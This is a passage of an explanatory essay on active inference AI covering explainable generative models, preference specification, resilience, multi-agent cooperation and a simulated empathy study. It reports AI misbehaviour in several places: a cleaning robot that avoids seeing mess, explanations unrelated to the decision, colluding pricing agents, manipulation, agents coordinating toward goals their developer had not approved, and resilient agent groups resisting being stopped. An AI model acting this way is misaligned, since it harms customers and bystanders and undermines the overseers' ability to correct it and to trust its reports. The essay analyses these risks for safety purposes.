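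For example, these models treat attention as a precision, γ, that sets how much weight an observation gets. The raincoat in the earlier example was four times as probable in rain as in dry weather. With γ as an exponent on the likelihood, the odds of rain become 4^γ to 1. Full attention (γ = 1) gives the same belief in rain as before, 0.8. A distracted glance (γ = 0.5) gives odds of 2 to 1, or a belief of 0.67. A system that models its own attention can report that it thinks rain is 67% likely and also that it was barely looking.

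### An AI that explains its decisions

The 2023 proposal builds on this in response to the "black box" problem: people can see what goes into a neural network and what comes out, but struggle to understand what happens in between. Such networks also usually don't report how confident they are. The proposed system has an explicit generative model, two levels above it for self-access, and an interface for communicating with people.

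| Part | What it does | What a person could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled generative model | Infers the state of the world and selects outward actions | What the system believes, how sure it is and which outcomes it prefers |
| Attention level | Takes those beliefs as data and adjusts what the system attends to | Which evidence got the most weight |
| Awareness level | Tracks where attention is | Whether the system registered that it was neglecting something |
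| Language interface | Turns the internal states into ordinary sentences, for example with a language model | A spoken or written reason for the decision |

The system would also keep a running model of its own goals and check its reasoning for errors and bias. If it turned down a loan, an auditor could see that it had put the chance of default at 30%, that most of this came from one missed payment, and that it had given little weight to the applicant's recent rise in income.

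The paper contains no experiment. The authors did not build the full system or test whether its explanations would help anyone. They cite earlier work as proof of concept, including a 2019 model by Smith and colleagues that could report its own emotional states. That supports the idea that such a model can describe itself, but it doesn't show that the approach would work for loans or medical diagnoses.

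The proposed interface is a weak point because it is a language model, which puts a black box between the readable model and the reader. The language model might give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with the decision. An engineer could at least test that reason. If the loan was supposedly refused because of the missed payment, the engineer could remove the missed payment from the readable model's beliefs and see whether the decision changes.

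The safety case depends on that kind of check. If a system's beliefs and preferences are explicit, people can look for a dangerous preference before they turn it on, and after an accident they can find out whether the cause was a false belief or a bad preference. On No Way Out, Albarracin described how this might work with AXIOM, which two teams of her colleagues had built to represent objects and their relations as well as pixels. Designers could give it a preference against harmful actions, and it could output the explanation "I avoided this path because I risked collision with a person."

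She also described Law as Code, a VERSES project that had by then produced one paper, on sustainability. By her account, the researchers tried to make an agent understand when a rule applies, as a court does when it accepts a plea of self-defence, rather than simply give it rules. Laws are the easy case, she said. Norms vary more, since some restaurants expect quiet and others don't, and values such as kindness vary more still. She would represent each as a probability distribution that shifts with context, broad for kindness and narrow for a law.

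### Specifying the preferences

Someone still has to decide what goes into those distributions. Albarracin explained how to rule out harmful actions, with "harmful" "being defined as XYZ within that domain", but most of the difficulty is in choosing that definition.

Kiefer discusses a well-known example, a cleaning robot that gets its reward when its sensors register no mess and so learns not to look at messy rooms. Active inference does not automatically prevent this. Suppose a designer gives the robot a preference of 0.99 for seeing a clean room and 0.01 for seeing a mess. It can look into a room that has an even chance of being dirty, or stare at a wall that it knows is clean. Looking only one step ahead, it scores the two plans as follows:

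G(look) = −0.5 ln 0.99 − 0.5 ln 0.01 − ln 2 ≈ 2.31 − 0.69 = 1.62

G(wall) = −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01

The robot chooses the option with the lower score, so it stares at the wall. Curiosity is worth only 0.69 nats here, far too little to change its choice. The designer can fix the problem by making the robot prefer that the rooms be clean, regardless of what it sees, or by having it plan far enough ahead to include the cleaning. Explicit preferences make the problem easier to fix, but only after someone has noticed the loophole.

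A more general reason to expect such trouble is that a designer can make the same mistakes with preferences as with rewards. Friston and colleagues treat a form of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a precise preference for a single outcome, called reward, and hardly any for others. The white paper's answer is that a good agent should satisfy many preferences at once, some firm, such as not being eaten, and some loose, such as coffee in the morning. That should make the agent less likely to sacrifice everything for one goal, but the designer then has many more preferences to get right, and they can conflict in more ways.

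People also disagree about what AI should value. Albarracin suggested to Hiott that people stop looking for an unbiased AI and build many local ones, each with a perspective that its users know about. That would help when a community's members agree with each other, but it does not settle what happens when two communities' systems have to share a road or a hospital. Albarracin acknowledged that the question of "who gets to define the bias" was unsolved.

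### Readable models and large ones

A readable model can also be wrong. Its labels show what the designer meant each variable to represent, but a variable may have come to track something else. If a hospital's system has a variable called "severity of illness" but learned it from past spending, it will rate poor patients as healthier than they are, and the label will make the mistake harder to notice. The white paper acknowledges that biased data will produce biased AI whatever the technology, and that technical means alone cannot solve this.

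Larger models are harder to read and to compute. The 2023 paper proposes a system that people can audit if they are fluent in such models, but nobody can read a model with a million variables that well. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million possible joint states, and one with 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Approximations avoid listing every state, but the white paper still cites severe computational challenges as a drawback of the probabilistic approach.

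No one has yet shown that active inference is practical at the scale of large neural networks. Albarracin told No Way Out that AXIOM could match other models with far less data and far fewer iterations, which would be an advantage, but she was not comparing it with a system that can write software or discuss law. In the 2026 empathy simulations by Albarracin and colleagues, the agents' world has only four states. The white paper allowed one year for the stage it equated with artificial general intelligence and two for AI that can take its users' perspective. Both periods have passed, and VERSES, one of the main groups trying to scale the method, has stopped its research. Its stated reasons were commercial, so this doesn't show that the method cannot scale.

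For now, people can't read the most capable systems. The 2023 proposal offers a compromise in which a readable model makes the decisions and a language model handles the conversation. People can then inspect the decisions, but the system can decide no better than its readable model. Developers who want the language model's abilities will be tempted to let it make decisions too.

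## Resilience and cooperation among many agents

Albarracin expects advanced AI to consist of many systems working together, so it matters whether such a group could survive if some of its members fail. The last chapter of her interview, "Resiliency", covers this. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, she suggested degeneracy to make systems more resilient, with some redundancy or extra capacity as a buffer against unforeseen events. She ended by comparing connected agents to natural ecosystems, which can adapt and recover.

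### Spare copies and different designs

A hospital that needs one generator in a power cut might buy three of the same model, which is redundancy. Suppose each fails to start 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three then fail together only 0.1% of the time. But identical machines also have identical flaws. If a bug in their control software stops all three 5% of the time, the chance of a blackout becomes

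0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, some fifty times higher. Buying a fourth generator of the same model would hardly help, because the bug would stop that one too.

Degeneracy would mean replacing two of the generators with, say, a battery bank and a gas turbine that don't run the same software. The bug could then stop only one of the three. Even if each design had a 5% chance of failing from a flaw of its own, each would fail 14.5% of the time and all three would fail together about 0.3% of the time. But different designs help only with failures they don't share, and a flood would still stop all three if they were in the same basement. They also cost more to run, since the staff have to understand three kinds of machine.

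The comparison with ecosystems supports the case for degeneracy. If bees, flies and moths all pollinate a meadow, the flowers can still produce seed after a disease kills the bees. But the meadow recovers without the bees, whereas people who join a network of AI agents will want to survive along with it. Connections spread both help and disease. In their white paper, Friston and colleagues want to avoid relationships like those between predators and prey, so even they would copy nature selectively.

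### Resilience in a single agent

In *Resilience and active inference* (2022), Miller, Albarracin and colleagues distinguish three meanings of resilience: inertia, the ability to resist change; elasticity, the ability to bounce back; and plasticity, the ability to find new ways of doing well. In active inference, inertia comes from very precise beliefs, which new evidence barely changes. Elasticity comes from preferences for certain states and plans for getting back to them, as when a runner takes water to avoid overheating. The paper links plasticity to redundancy and degeneracy.

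The first two kinds of resilience can do harm. Someone who is certain that the Earth is flat can keep gathering evidence without changing their mind, especially among friends who agree. A soldier who takes stimulants to stay alert in battle may go back to them at home, where they no longer help. An agent that only resists change or returns to its old habits will struggle once the world changes. *Resilience phenotypes derived from an active inference account of allostasis*, which uses the same three meanings of resilience, also notes the risk of inflexibility.

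To define degeneracy mathematically, Miller and colleagues split the complexity term of variational free energy in two:

KL[q(s) || p(s)] = −E_q[ln p(s)] − (−E_q[ln q(s)])

The first part measures how surprising the agent's new beliefs are by the standards of its old ones. The part in brackets is the entropy, or spread, of the new beliefs, which they call degeneracy. For the person who saw the raincoat, the first part is 0.69 and the degeneracy is 0.50, which leaves the complexity of 0.19 from the earlier example.

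The entropy measures how many explanations the agent still takes seriously, not how many ways of coping it has, such as generators and batteries. The person's entropy would be 0.50 whether they owned an umbrella, a raincoat and a car or none of these. Keeping several explanations open may well help an agent change its plans, but the paper's argument for this is conceptual and isn't tested in a simulation.

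### A shared model of the world

The white paper describes how many agents might think together. Suppose someone in a dark room feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and concludes it is an elephant. Six people can reach that conclusion faster if each feels a different part and tells the others what they find. This works only if they share enough of a generative model to understand one another's reports. For example, they must all know what a trunk is.

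The benefit depends on the reports being independent. If each of six reports doubles the odds of an elephant, together they multiply the odds by 64. If five people just repeat what the first one said, the evidence still only doubles the odds, but a listener who doesn't know this will become far too confident. The generators with a shared flaw also lack independence. In an earlier simulation by Albarracin and others, which Miller and colleagues cite, agents protected their precise beliefs by staying in echo chambers.

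Friston and colleagues propose that agents exchange probabilities, so that each message includes how uncertain the sender is. A message would also identify which part of the shared model it concerned and where it came from, which could help a listener spot repetition. Each agent would listen to the messages it expected to learn most from. As a first step, the researchers want a common language and protocol for such messages, with locations built in.

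They also say the members must differ. They reject the ant colony as a model because most ants are replaceable copies, whereas each person knows something that nobody else does. The members still need some agreement, since agents that share beliefs can predict each other. The white paper does not show how a network would keep enough agreement to cooperate and enough variety to catch its mistakes.

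The theory of shared intelligence is rated "established" in its own table of progress, while a working demonstration and large-scale use are both "aspirational". The "established" rating is itself generous. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, proved a link between individual and collective inference, but only for agents they had designed for the purpose, and they called the general relationship an open question. As a group, these agents behave like a spin glass, a physicist's model of many small magnets that push each other to point the same way or opposite ways.

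*As One and Many* (2024) adds that a group of active inference agents can count as a larger agent if it maintains its own Markov blanket. By that standard, connecting many agents does not automatically produce a collective mind.

Simulations have made more progress with small groups. In *Interactive inference (2022)*, two agents have to meet at either a red or a blue goal, and each watches the other's movements to work out which. If one heads towards red, the other considers red more likely to be the joint goal. An agent may also choose a route because it is informative, even if it is longer. Research on larger groups continues. *What the flock knows that the birds do not (2025)*, for example, explores how joint agency might emerge in a flock.

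### Shared protentions

*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can pursue a goal together because they share expectations about what comes next. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the descriptive study of experience), called this implicit sense of what comes next "protention". For example, two people carrying a sofa through a doorway each expect the other to tilt it at the right moment, usually without thinking about it.

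People often pick these up from cues. A path across a park shows where others have walked and encourages the next person to walk there too, which deepens the path. Someone who sees a stranger in a white coat near a hospital can guess both the stranger's job and what the coat means to the stranger.

The paper describes this with category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine. It first represents an agent's boundary as a list of the configurations the agent can take and the inputs it could receive in each. A person with closed eyes, for example, can hear but not see. It then gives every agent a model that predicts what all the agents will do and how the environment will respond, though nothing yet makes these models agree with each other.

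The authors use sheaves for that. Sheaves join local information into a whole when the pieces match where they overlap. Suppose three hikers have maps of neighbouring valleys. They can join the maps into one if the edges match, but not if one map shows a bridge where another shows only a river. In that case, they can see from the mismatch what they need to discuss. Similarly, agents whose models fit together may share protentions, while a mismatch between their models reveals a disagreement.

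The formalism describes consensus among agents, but agents can agree and still be wrong, as when all their maps show a bridge that has since collapsed. They would still need new observations to find out whether the consensus was true. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that the paper does not yet provide a specific, testable model.

### Empathy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The 2026 paper on empathy does have results. Albarracin, its first author, conceived the study, implemented the model and ran the simulations. The latest version, dated 14 August 2026, includes corrected analyses. Albarracin and her colleagues distinguish predicting what a partner will do from caring how the partner fares, which people often confuse.

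Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents choose at the same time, so each has to predict the other's move.

To do so, an agent gives its partner a model with the same structure as its own but unknown settings. It first assumes that the partner wants points for itself and will respond to how often the agent has cooperated. It also keeps many guesses about how willing the partner is to cooperate, how much it returns favours, how consistent it is and how much it cares about others. After each round, guesses that predicted the partner's move gain weight. Suppose two guesses start with equal weight, and one gives cooperation a 90% chance while the other gives it 30%. If the partner cooperates, their weights become 75% and 25%. The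 agent relies on the guesses when they agree and falls back on its initial assumption when they don't.

This is a limited kind of perspective-taking. A separate module makes the predictions, and the agent does not run a full copy of its own planning from the partner's point of view. Nor does it share the partner's feelings. Its concern is a single number, the empathy parameter λ, which the researchers set in advance:

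G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

Here G_self and G_other are each player's expected points with the sign flipped, so lower is better. At λ = 0 the agent considers only its own points, and at λ = 1 only its partner's. Agents that are learning about their partner also get a bonus for moves likely to reveal how much the partner cares.

The payoffs determine how much concern an agent needs. If the partner cooperates, an agent that cooperates rather than defecting loses 2 points and its partner gains 3. That is worthwhile if 3λ is greater than 2(1 − λ), which means λ above 0.4. If the partner defects, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 4, so any λ above 0.2 is enough. An agent with λ above 0.4 therefore prefers to cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do, and no longer faces a dilemma.

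The agents choose with some randomness, so cooperation rises steeply but not all at once. When both have the same λ, they both cooperate in this share of rounds:

| λ of both agents | Learning about the partner | Not learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

For agents that don't learn, an approximate formula gives λ = 0.451 as the steepest point of the rise. Pairs with high λ also recover quickly when one agent defects by chance, while pairs with low λ tend to get stuck in mutual defection.

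The paper also reports that the threshold depends on how one approaches it. With the partner's λ fixed at 0.7 and learning switched off, one analysis finds mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds when the other agent's λ is only 0.2, but another analysis, apparently of the same situation, finds 1.8%. The choice rule gives almost exactly 50% for an agent that expects its partner to defect and 1.8% for one that expects cooperation. The lower threshold therefore probably comes from a different assumption about the partner, and the figures in the table are safer to rely on.

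The researchers compared three kinds of agent to separate the effects of prediction and concern. Pairs of selfish agents never both cooperated, whether or not they could learn about their partners. Pairs of learning agents with λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The researchers conclude that understanding a partner does not by itself produce cooperation. That is true here, but the set-up almost guarantees it because the agents looked only one round ahead. In a single round, defection earns a selfish player more whatever the partner does, so no prediction could give it a reason to cooperate.

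Looking further ahead can change this. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when they considered one round and 95% when they considered two, because the longer plan took into account that cooperating now would bring cooperation later. But when two agents with λ = 0.3 played each other, planning three rounds ahead instead of one lowered mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 14.1%, because neither responded much to the other's last move. The authors accept that patient self-interest might produce some of the cooperation that λ produces in their model.

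Fixed concern for a partner is a weakness when the partner doesn't return it. Agents with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with selfish ones and finished almost 5 points a round behind, nearly the largest gap possible. Against a partner that always defected, such an agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. In the resilience paper's terms, it has elasticity, because it returns to cooperation after a slip, but lacks plasticity, because it cannot stop cooperating when cooperation is a mistake. The paper that tested these agents suggests letting λ fall when a partner exploits the agent and rise when the partner reciprocates. It describes an adaptive version as ongoing work but does not test one.

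The authors say that these results do not require active inference, and that any system should behave similarly if it separates its predictions about a partner from the value it gives the partner's outcomes. In their view, the advantage of active inference is that it puts the agent's own interests, the partner's interests and the value of information on a common scale.

### From cooperation to safety

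In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and "cooperating" means that both keep quiet, which helps them at the prosecutor's expense. The simulated agents also ignore how their cooperation affects outsiders, because λ covers only the partner. If every round of mutual cooperation took 10 points from a bystander, they would behave exactly as before. Two companies' pricing agents could likewise cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense.

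Albarracin and colleagues suggest extending the formula to larger groups by averaging the scores of all the other agents. Anyone left out of that average would still have no weight in the formula. The authors list the formation of in-groups and out-groups as a question for future work. Including everyone affected would help, but a designer would first have to decide who is affected and what is good for them, which brings back the problem of specifying preferences.

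Modelling other people can also help an agent manipulate them. The paper warns of this and presents its results as direct evidence, since selfish agents that predict their partners can exploit empathic ones. But selfish agents that never learn about their partners do just as well, with the same lead of 4.99 points a round, because always defecting is enough to beat an agent that always cooperates. A negotiation would be a better test, because an agent could gain by discovering what its partner fears or wrongly believes.

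Agents can cooperate without being designed to. *METR's Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration (2026)*, by a group that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had coordinated toward goals their developer had not approved.

Resilience would make a harmful group harder to stop. Suppose its members can communicate in three different ways, and each attempt to block one works 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three attempts would succeed only 73% of the time, so the group would stay connected in the other 27% of cases. Miller and colleagues suggest that models of resilience could help people weaken a harmful process as well as strengthen a good one, for example by finding something that all its parts depend on. The people overseeing the agents can use degeneracy too. Monitors of different designs have a better chance of catching what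 one of them overlooks than three copies of the same program, which will all miss the same things.
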